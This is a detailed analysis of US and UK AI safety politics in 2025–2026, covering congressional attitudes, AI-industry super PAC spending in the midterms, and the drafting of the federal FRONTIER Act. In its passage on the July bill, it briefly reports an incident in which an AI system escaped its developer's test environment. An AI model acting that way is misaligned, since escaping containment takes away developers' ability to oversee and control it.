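Politicians rarely discussed extreme risks in the first year after ChatGPT. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) covers 74 opinion articles on AI that leading Swedish newspapers published up to October 2023. Eleven were mainly about long-term risks, including threats to human existence, and academics working alone wrote eight of those. Politicians wrote 14 of the 74 articles but none of the 11 on long-term risks. The sample is small, and the paper's table gives a risk category for only 12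 of the politicians' 14 articles.

In June 2025, members of both US parties discussed loss of control over AI at a House hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* and described a "rogue AI army" as a wake-up call (US Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, who thought the testimony had frightened many of his colleagues. But Krishnamoorthi's main concern was that China would dominate artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities). That fear could lead a member to support either safety rules or faster development.

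For *What Washington says about AGI*, Roe (2026) had one language model research every member of Congress and another score their statements. In January 2026, about 20 members took AGI seriously, and for 151 the search found no substantial quotes about AI. The post names 21 members: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. Roe describes nine of the Democrats as at least somewhat concerned about safety, compared with about four of the Republicans. Most of the other Republicans talked only about losing a race to China. Interest in AGI was therefore not partisan, but members' conclusions about it differed by party.

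By November, Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, had counted 42 senators (42%) and 120 House members (28%) in the incoming Congress who had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. A language model did the first grading, and Amram checked nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members. The total isn't directly comparable with Roe's January count, which was about an eighth as large, because Roe counted members who took AGI seriously and Amram counted members who had said something serious about catastrophe. Some of the rise is probably real, since many members spoke up for the first time after a series of incidents that summer and autumn.

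In Britain, supporters of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reported that more than 125 "U.K. lawmakers" backed the campaign. lgonza's May breakdown, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, shows that 93 of the 125 signatories sat in Westminster (about 6% of the two Houses) and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The press total of more than 100 in December 2025 therefore probably included some members of the devolved legislatures.

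Signing such a statement commits a member to more than a remark in a debate does, because the statement includes a demand for legislation. But the number of signatures also depends on how hard the campaigners work. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about half of the politicians it met who weren't already supporters signed. Members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the post, and ControlAI supplied much of the data. About 46 MPs had signed the statement, but only 11 sponsored the amendment on emergency shutdown powers.

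### From speeches to votes

In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and party leaders in Congress responded within days. Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, demanded "decisive congressional action immediately" to slow AI down. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said companies could slow down on their own but a moratorium on development would give China the lead, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* described divisions within each party. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, while Johnson opposed emergency action. Some Democrats preferred mandatory risk reports to the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders wanted.

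Congress then left to campaign without passing an AI law. WYSO reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. Jeffries could call for immediate action at little risk, since Republicans decided which bills reached the House floor.

Public statements don't show which measures a member would accept. Common Dreams' *Amid Urgent Demand for Oversight, Analysis Details 105 US Lawmakers Personally Invested* describes two bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would have the government write voluntary standards for companies. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a regulator existed. A count of members who had warned about rogue AI could put all four sponsors in the same group.

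Ro Khanna, who supported a veto of SB 1047 in 2024, has since called for a federal AI regulator and backed "kill switches" for dangerous systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to block state AI laws, called AI "scary stuff" and hoped for progress on a bill about catastrophic risks. Either man may have changed his mind as the technology advanced, or both may have believed all along that Congress should regulate AI rather than the states.

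Parties do not always vote as their attitudes to AI would suggest. In national parliaments, radical left parties are the most in favour of regulating AI, yet most of the Left group in the European Parliament voted against the AI Act in March 2024, perhaps because they wanted a stricter law. The European People's Party, whose national members mostly describe AI as an opportunity, supported the Act almost unanimously. In the United States, NOTUS found a wide gap between the parties' attitudes, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, and the House voted 409 to 2 to ban publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

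Party discipline also affects how well speeches predict votes. A British backbencher can give a speech about human extinction from AI and still vote with the government against an AI amendment, so in Britain the leaders' position is a better guide to the result than the number of worried members. Individual statements should be more informative in the US Congress, where members more often vote independently, but they are an incomplete guide because about half the members had said too little about AI for NOTUS to classify them.

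Collecting speeches and votes from the same people is a good way to find out how far speech predicts votes. Trechsel and Canalejo-Molero are doing this for Swiss digital policy in *The Supply-Side of Digitalization Politics*, which combines 1.7 million parliamentary speeches from 1999 to 2023 with votes on 69 digital matters and the stated preferences of more than 5,000 candidates. Their preliminary finding is that the usual party divisions explain positions on digital issues poorly. A similar study of AI safety would have far fewer votes to analyze.

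## Campaign money and voters in the 2026 midterm elections

By the time Congress left to campaign in 2026, two networks of campaign groups, both with donors from the AI industry, were trying to change how supporting or opposing an AI law would affect a candidate's chances of election. American candidates faced a threat from donors, who could pay for a rival's advertising, whereas large parties in Europe had faced one from green parties.

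Both networks work through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate's campaign.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants Congress to pass a single national AI framework that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* traces $50 million of its funding to the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Ron Conway, the investor who lobbied against SB 1047, gave $500,000.

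The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A third branch, Building the Future, began running ads in October 2026 for candidates who favour data centres. The network's nonprofit arm runs issue campaigns and doesn't have to name its donors.

The cryptocurrency industry had already used this strategy. Its super PAC, Fairshake, spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Brown lost, and other politicians could see that they might lose their seats too if they opposed the industry.

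A few months after Leading the Future was founded, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Like Leading the Future, it has separate branches for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy PAC) and Republicans (Defending Our Values). The named donors to its lead committee include Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who gave $1 million, and several Anthropic employees, according to Transformer's *Public First* (2026). Much of the money comes through a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not disclose its donors.

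Anthropic itself gave the nonprofit $40 million, half in February 2026 and half in July. Anthropic (2026) said the nonprofit could not use either donation to influence any candidate's election. According to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, many news reports had assumed that the first donation could be used this way, and neither Anthropic nor the nonprofit corrected them until a reporter asked.

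The restriction on Anthropic's $40 million probably matters less than it seems to. A nonprofit of this kind can't have campaigning as its main activity, which usually means that less than half of its spending can go to campaigns. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's money on public education, it can spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections. Without Anthropic, those donors would have had to pay for the education as well. The boundary between education and campaigning is also vague. One of the group's ads said that New Jersey needed leaders like Representative Josh Gottheimer and asked people to call him, but didn't tell them how to vote.

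### Why the totals differ

Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

| What the figure counts | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised, by the group's own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| All midterm spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by the group's own account |
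| Direct spending for or against federal candidates | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |

Leading the Future claims $140 million, including its affiliates' money, but its super PACs' federal filings show only $80.8 million. The rest may have gone to the nonprofit, or it may never have arrived, since NDTV Profit describes the total as "committed" and reports that Brockman backed out of a planned $25 million donation. Public First's $80 million includes its nonprofit's money, so some of it was never available for elections.

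The spending totals in the second row come from the same NDTV Profit article, which doesn't break them down. They probably include state races, issue advertising and money passed to other groups. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the winning Republican candidate for governor of Florida, which a total for federal races alone would exclude. Public First gave $3 million to a separate committee that supported Scott Wiener, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

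Leading the Future's direct spending was about 40% higher than Public First's, although the broader totals suggest that Public First spent more. Direct spending is the best basis for comparison because super PACs must report it candidate by candidate. Public First's figure adds the totals for its two party branches in Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Adding up what each branch raised would count the same dollars twice. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that $24.5 million of the $25 million that branch raised came from Leading the Future.

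### The New York primary

Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, the state legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary would effectively choose its next representative. He proposed mandatory reporting and independent safety tests for frontier models, and a possible "kill switch" if development turned catastrophic.

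Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025. Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that the group's first ad criticised Bores for wanting to regulate AI at the state level, while an ad it released at the same time for a Texas Republican didn't mention AI directly. Later ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company that sells to the government.

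Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, and Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him. Two smaller groups spent almost $6 million more on his side. A crypto executive funded one, and AI workers and people with links to the AI safety movement funded the other. News reports in June gave a total of $27 million for the race, which included the smaller groups but put Public First's share at about $13 million.

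Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June. With most votes counted, Lasher had 39% and Bores had 35%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Lasher had advantages unrelated to AI. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman and Lasher's mentor, endorsed him, as did Governor Hochul, his former employer. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

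Some of Bores's allies think the attack helped him. Nathan Calvin, who had worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% in November to 31% the day before the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61% to 68%, so Bores gained partly because the other candidates faded. Counting only the two of them, Bores's share of the odds still rose from about 14% to 31%. The attack brought him national publicity and then money, but nobody can tell how he would have done if he hadn't been attacked.

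Leading the Future gained little on policy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Changing one vote in Congress may not have been its main purpose. One network wanted other politicians to be afraid to lead on AI regulation, and the other wanted them to know they would have support. A legislator who cares mainly about keeping their seat might notice only that the best-known sponsor of an AI safety law had lost.

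Leading the Future spent directly against no candidate other than Bores. Brockman withdrew his second $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the New York campaign, and Conway said in October that he would not donate again. Other legislators therefore had less reason to expect similar spending against them. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, who openly criticized AI industry money, won his primary on the same night as the New York primary.

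### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They also took six governorships from Republicans.

Two state legislators known for AI legislation won seats in the U.S. House. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will represent San Francisco. Manny Rutinel, whom NDTV Profit calls an architect of Colorado's AI law, will represent a district in that state. Public First helped both men, although Colorado's law dealt with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk.

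Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won their races. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Leading the Future's higher win rate may partly reflect support for candidates who would have won anyway.

Suppose a network gives $200,000 each to 40 candidates in safe seats and $4 million each to five in close races. All 40 candidates in safe seats win, along with one of the five in close races. The network can announce a win rate of 91%, although $16 million of its $28 million went to candidates who lost.

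Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and ten of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. Fairshake also opposed Sherrod Brown, who won even though the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate.

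Leading the Future also preferred safe seats. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's branches then made one large bet, spending about $5 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Two House Republicans in Montana and North Carolina, whom Leading the Future had backed with over $500,000 each, also lost.

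Public First's record also looks worse when measured by dollars rather than by candidates. Bores alone accounts for 57% of its direct spending. It spent comparatively little on its ten winners, some of whom, such as Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, were already in Congress.

A winner may also disagree with the network that paid for the ads. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who received $1.1 million in support from Leading the Future, called for "federal guardrails" after the election. Donalds backed state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. These donors mostly get a chance to make their case to members they have helped, which is most useful for blocking or diluting a bill. AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out, and Democrats will have 56.

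### What voters were worried about

In NBC News' exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, though news reports disagree about whether the issue also included AI. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe it as data centres, while Lau and colleagues describe it as AI and data centres together. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good.

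One voter can call several issues crucial, so the combined figure of 56% doesn't mean that AI decided most people's votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not their most crucial issue. AI looks less important in polls that compare issues against each other. In January, Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though no other issue had risen as much over the previous year.

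The exit poll figures are even less informative about AI safety, because they don't separate catastrophic risk from worries such as electricity bills. An August survey of 1,000 adults is more useful because it asked people to explain their views of data centres in their own words. According to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% noise and other effects on their quality of life, and 10% the cost of utilities. Another 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. Some of them may have had catastrophic risk in mind, and one wanted AI "proven safe" before anyone deployed it on a massive scale, but the category includes much more than concern about catastrophe.

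Americans also worried about jobs. In a March poll reported in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seven in ten expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Candidates also talked about children. Annie Andrews, who defeated Graham, wanted phone-free schools and stronger protections for children online. Catastrophic risk came up less often, though Jon Ossoff, the Georgia Democrat, mentioned human extinction in his victory speech when he accused technology billionaires of building bunkers.

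The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey from February and March, found that 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53% of Republicans. Asked who should take the lead, 52% chose the federal government and 15% the states. Leading the Future can cite the preference for federal leadership when it argues for a national law, but that preference doesn't support making the law weak.

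### The data centre moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres. This was separate from the ban on superintelligence that Sanders sought with Greg Casar. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, where data centres are a major industry, called the moratorium "idiocy" at an Axios event in March. Among other Democrats, however, Lasher supported a national moratorium, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the race for governor of Texas, promised one in her state.

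A halt to data centre construction would address voters' most common complaints, which were about water, noise and electricity. It could also slow frontier model development by limiting the supply of computing power, so some people who worry about catastrophic risk may welcome it. But a company could still train and release a dangerous model in a finished data centre, and the halt alone would not require the company to test that model, publish a safety plan or report an accident.

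Democrats who agree with Warner can respond to the same anger with more modest measures. They could end tax breaks for data centres, make the owners pay for new power lines, or let towns refuse permission to build. These measures would give voters who dislike a nearby data centre a tangible result. A party could then campaign as tough on AI without adopting any requirements for OpenAI or Anthropic. The argument between Warner and Sanders would be about how much data centre construction to allow.

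Ballot measures already offer voters that kind of response. In November, voters approved 40 of 41 measures restricting data centres and related construction, including an outright ban in Ohio. Such measures may make voters less insistent on action from Congress. They may also add to the pressure on Congress by showing members that opposing the industry is popular. Lasher supported both a moratorium and the RAISE Act, which shows that the two causes can go together.

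### AI's share of the Democratic victory

Most of the national swing had other causes. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump. Most voters said his tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration policies had gone too far and military action against Iran had been wrong. Young voters, Latinos and women moved back towards the Democrats, and a majority of each group said the cost of living was crucial to their vote.

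Data centres overlap with that last concern because people blame them for higher electricity bills. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but it doesn't show that data centres changed anyone's vote. Trump had strongly supported building them, so some people may have turned against data centres because they had already turned against Trump. CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mostly for Republican candidates.

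Individual races are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Ohio, Brown's allies attacked the Republican senator, Jon Husted, for supporting tax breaks for data centre developers. The Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had called the issue an "anchor" around Husted's neck, so the party's strategists evidently thought it mattered. But Democrats also won where the Republican had changed sides. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had once promised to make the state the "epicenter" of AI development. He later announced a halt to new data centre permits, but still lost to Hinojosa. She said that the halt existed "in name only", and Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that the state was still issuing some permits. Meguid's theory predicts that adopting a rival's position fails when voters don't believe it, but Abbott might have lost that year whatever he had said about data centres.

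The results are better evidence about the risks of supporting a safety law than about the rewards. Wiener and Rutinel won after making AI regulation a large part of their public records, and Bores lost to another supporter of the RAISE Act. Wiener's seat was safe for Democrats. Rutinel had a harder race against a Republican incumbent, whom Public First spent about $600,000 to oppose. He made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign, and his victory is good evidence that a candidate with such a record can win a competitive seat. But in such a strong year for Democrats, he might have won without mentioning AI.

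## The federal frontier AI bill, June to December 2026

While the two campaign networks were spending on the primaries, two members of the US House of Representatives tried to settle the dispute over state AI laws with a compromise. Frontier developers would accept federal safety duties, and states would lose some of their power to regulate those developers. The 2025 moratorium had offered its opponents no federal safety duties in return.

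Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had co-chaired the House task force on AI, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to LawAI, a research institute. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

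### What each side would get

The draft's full duties applied to developers that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to the summary from Rep. Trahan's office, these developers would have had to publish and follow a safety plan and report critical incidents within 15 days. AI companies that retaliated against a whistleblower would have owed double back pay.

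The draft also went further than any state law by requiring an outside body to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough. Developers would have had to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to do this and to check that they followed their own plans. The Illinois audit covers only whether developers follow their plans.

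In return, states could not have enforced laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated how people use AI. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, Trahan's office said that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Federal duties would replace them, and state attorneys general could enforce those duties. A state could not have enforced its own law or made it stricter, which would normally count as overriding it, although the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state laws.

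*Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, compared the arrangement to the Clean Air Act and argued that having several enforcers protects the public if the federal government does nothing. That is an advantage over leaving enforcement to one administration. But the comparison is too favorable to the arrangement, because the Clean Air Act generally lets states set stricter limits for factories and power stations.

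Accounts of the draft also differ on which provisions would have expired. The official summary gives a three-year limit only for preemption, but Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the transparency and audit duties would lapse too. Roll Call's report that the Center's authority would end after three years may explain the difference. In that case, the duties could have stayed in the law with no office to license the auditors.

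### Objections from both sides

On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress asking it to remove the preemption clause. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The lawmakers warned that the technology industry would "weaponize" the clause in court, Broadband Breakfast reported.

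Their fear was reasonable because development and use are hard to separate. A state ban on chatbots encouraging children to harm themselves sounds like a rule about use, but a company that could comply only by retraining its model could argue that the ban regulates development. The even split between the parties also makes sense, since the clause would have taken power from state legislators of both parties.

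Trahan faced pressure from her own side. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements against preemption in Massachusetts. Its president, Brad Carson, who also co-founded Public First, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper. Its co-chairs said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, had led the House task force with Obernolte. House Democratic leaders were also preparing their own AI proposals for the midterms, and a deal with a senior Republican would have competed with them.

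Industry groups were more positive but wanted to concede less in exchange for preemption. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the draft. NetChoice, another trade group, broadly supported the effort but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" that might expose trade secrets. According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements for companies. It might therefore not have supported the draft, even with the preemption it had sought since 2025.

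### Eleven bills and eight committees

The draft covered so many subjects that, as one bill, it could have gone to as many as eight House committees, any of which could have held it up. The sponsors therefore split it by subject into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The article does not make clear whether the safety bill is one of the 11. The Science Committee approved its share, including bills on research, in July.

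Obernolte, Trahan and the four other members who had backed the draft introduced its safety part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The House referred it primarily to the Energy and Commerce Committee and secondarily to the Science Committee (BillTrack50, *US HR9925*, 2026). Of the four other backers, only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, sat on Energy and Commerce, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

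Splitting the draft let the easier parts advance but left the safety bill without the grants and training programmes that might have attracted votes. South Korea's parties had kept such benefits and a safety duty in one law, which passed almost unanimously. Obernolte planned to recombine the bills. He told a conference in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined bill in December. He called the process "frustratingly slow". None of the bills had reached the House floor by then.

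The FRONTIER Act lacked whistleblower protections, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The protections may have been left out because employment law usually belongs to another committee. A bill that depends on companies to report their own accidents is weaker if employees have no protected way to report what a company leaves out.

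### What the July bill changed

The FRONTIER Act based its tiers partly on spending. To be in the middle tier, a developer had to have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. For the top tier, the figures were $5 billion and $10 billion.

These thresholds increased some companies' duties and reduced others'. Suppose a software company has annual sales of $600 million, has spent $700 million on AI over three years, and has trained one model above 10^26 operations. Under the June draft it would have had every duty. Under the July bill it would only have to publish a report on each new model and report incidents. A start-up that has annual sales of $30 million and has spent $3 billion on AI would have had no duties in June, but in July it would have to publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit. The change probably improved the bill,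 because spending on AI is a better sign than sales that a company is building a dangerous model. But the Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if cheaper training let smaller developers build dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The bill text on Rep. Trahan's website requires only a yearly outside audit for middle-tier developers, to check whether they followed their own plans. Top-tier developers also need a licensed organisation to assess at least every six months whether their precautions are adequate. The bill defines precautions as adequate if they keep a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. A developer that gets a bad assessment has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do in response. The bill itself doesn't require it to follow the assessment's recommendations, though the department's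 rules could make corrections mandatory in some cases.

If the assessors find an imminent catastrophic risk, they must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend work on the model for up to 45 days and, after a written finding, for renewable periods of 90 days. Violating such an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day and, if deliberate, up to ten years in prison. The June summary listed no such emergency power. Houchin tied the bill to an incident that week in which an AI system had escaped its developer's test environment, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office.

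The sponsors also narrowed preemption to state rules on developer disclosures, outside audits and incident reports, and only where those rules concern catastrophic risk. This answered the main objection of Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft and, according to Lori Trahan's office, now supports the bill. State protections for whistleblowers would probably survive, since they are not among the three subjects. Bans on releasing dangerous models are not among them either, so New York's original release ban, the strictest rule any of the three states had passed, might have survived even though the clause would displace the much milder law that replaced it. A court could still find that such a ban obstructed the federal scheme.

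The July bill would affect fewer state laws than the draft, but it dropped the draft's three-year limit, so the effect would last until Congress changed the law.

The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. It sets no start date for preemption, which would presumably begin when the bill became law, but developers would have a year before they had to publish a federal safety plan. California has required such plans since January 2026. If the state had to stop enforcing that requirement at once, developers could go a year with no legal duty to have a plan. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases. Congress could easily add this provision, and it would add little burden for companies because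 most already comply with California's law.

### Government tests and voluntary access

Two other federal approaches relied on the government rather than private auditors. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy run mandatory tests for every developer above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

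The senators' bill is stricter than the FRONTIER Act because the government would test each model before its public release. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer may publish its risk assessment on the day it releases the model, and it chooses and pays its own auditor. The House bill limits this conflict of interest by forbidding payments that depend on the audit's result. The senators' bill avoids the conflict, but the Department of Energy would need enough skilled staff to test every frontier model without long delays.

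On 2 June, two days before Obernolte and Trahan published their draft, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the order sought access to models up to 30 days before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Broadband Breakfast described the order as scaled back from stricter oversight. It put no duty on developers and displaced no state law, so it avoided both issues in dispute in Congress.

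Access soon looked less voluntary when the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, as Lawfare reported. LawAI argued that it is a serious problem for the government to use powers not designed for frontier AI and give the company no due process.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency section would partly solve this problem. It contains the bill's most forceful power but also protects developers. It gives them a hearing and access to the courts, and it bars every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could try to avoid that limit by citing another reason, such as trade policy, because the section covers only actions based wholly or substantially on catastrophic risk.

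### The November outline and floor preemption

On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, Trahan released an outline of a new version of the bill. It changes the preemption clause to floor preemption, which lets stricter state laws stand. She had not published the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version expands incident reporting. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement.

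In the table, a dash means that neither Broadband Breakfast nor Lau and colleagues reported a change.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Changes in the November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations: basic duties above $50 million in annual revenue, full duties above $500 million | Basic duties for every developer with a model above 10^26 operations; more for those that have spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and most for those that have spent $10 billion, with revenue minimums for both | – |
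| Audits | Licensed body checks compliance and adequacy every six months | Yearly compliance audit for the middle and top tiers; licensed body also assesses adequacy for the top tier at least every six months | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | More incident reporting |
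| Maximum penalty | $1 million a day | $1 million a day for most violations; $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order | – |
| Emergency powers | None | Commerce can suspend or restrict a model | – |
| Effect on state laws | Displaces laws on AI development | Displaces duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Displaces only weaker state laws |
| Expiry | Preemption ends after three years | None | – |

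If the July bill became law on 1 March 2027, its floor preemption clause would stop Illinois from enforcing the yearly audit requirement that starts in 2028, because outside audits are one of the three subjects closed to the states. Illinois might argue that the clause bars only "new" obligations and that it enacted its audit requirement before the bill became law. That argument would probably fail, because the July summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law as one of the clause's targets.

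The federal bill would change little for the largest developers, whose federal audits would be due by 1 March 2028. But the software company with $600 million in annual revenue would avoid the audit Illinois would have required, because the federal requirement does not cover companies that have spent less than $1 billion on AI. The bill would also prevent Illinois from responding to an accident by requiring auditors to judge whether safety plans are good enough.

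Under the November outline, Illinois could keep any audit requirement that protects people more than the federal one. It could probably keep requiring audits of the software company, and it could add a stricter audit later. For the largest developers, the state audit would be weaker than the federal assessment, so federal law might override it.

But someone would have to decide which law is "more protective", which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes as an open question. If judges compared the two laws as a whole, they might find the federal one more protective because of its emergency powers, and Illinois would lose its audit even for the company that would get no federal audit. If they compared the laws duty by duty, Illinois would keep its audit. A floor reliably protects state laws only if the final text specifies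 which comparison to use.

### Passing a bill in the next Congress

Floor preemption gives developers one set of minimum duties but lets any state add to them, which removes most of what Obernolte got from the exchange. In July both sponsors had praised a national standard, and Trahan had promised developers "a single, clear" one. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. This does not mean he has rejected the changes, and he may still be negotiating.

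The election probably explains Trahan's change better than any new argument about state laws does. In June, Republicans controlled the House, and Trahan had to accept preemption to get a Republican partner. From January, Democrats will decide which bills get a vote. Axios predicted in June that a Democratic House would turn to the party's own framework instead of the bipartisan deal. Trahan's bill has a better chance of becoming that framework if it sets a minimum standard that states can exceed.

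The bill will still need some Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Obernolte's name on the bill would help win those votes and avoid a veto. He might accept federal duties as a minimum that states could exceed if Congress set them so high that few states wanted to, but the industry groups that favor preemption mostly want lighter duties.

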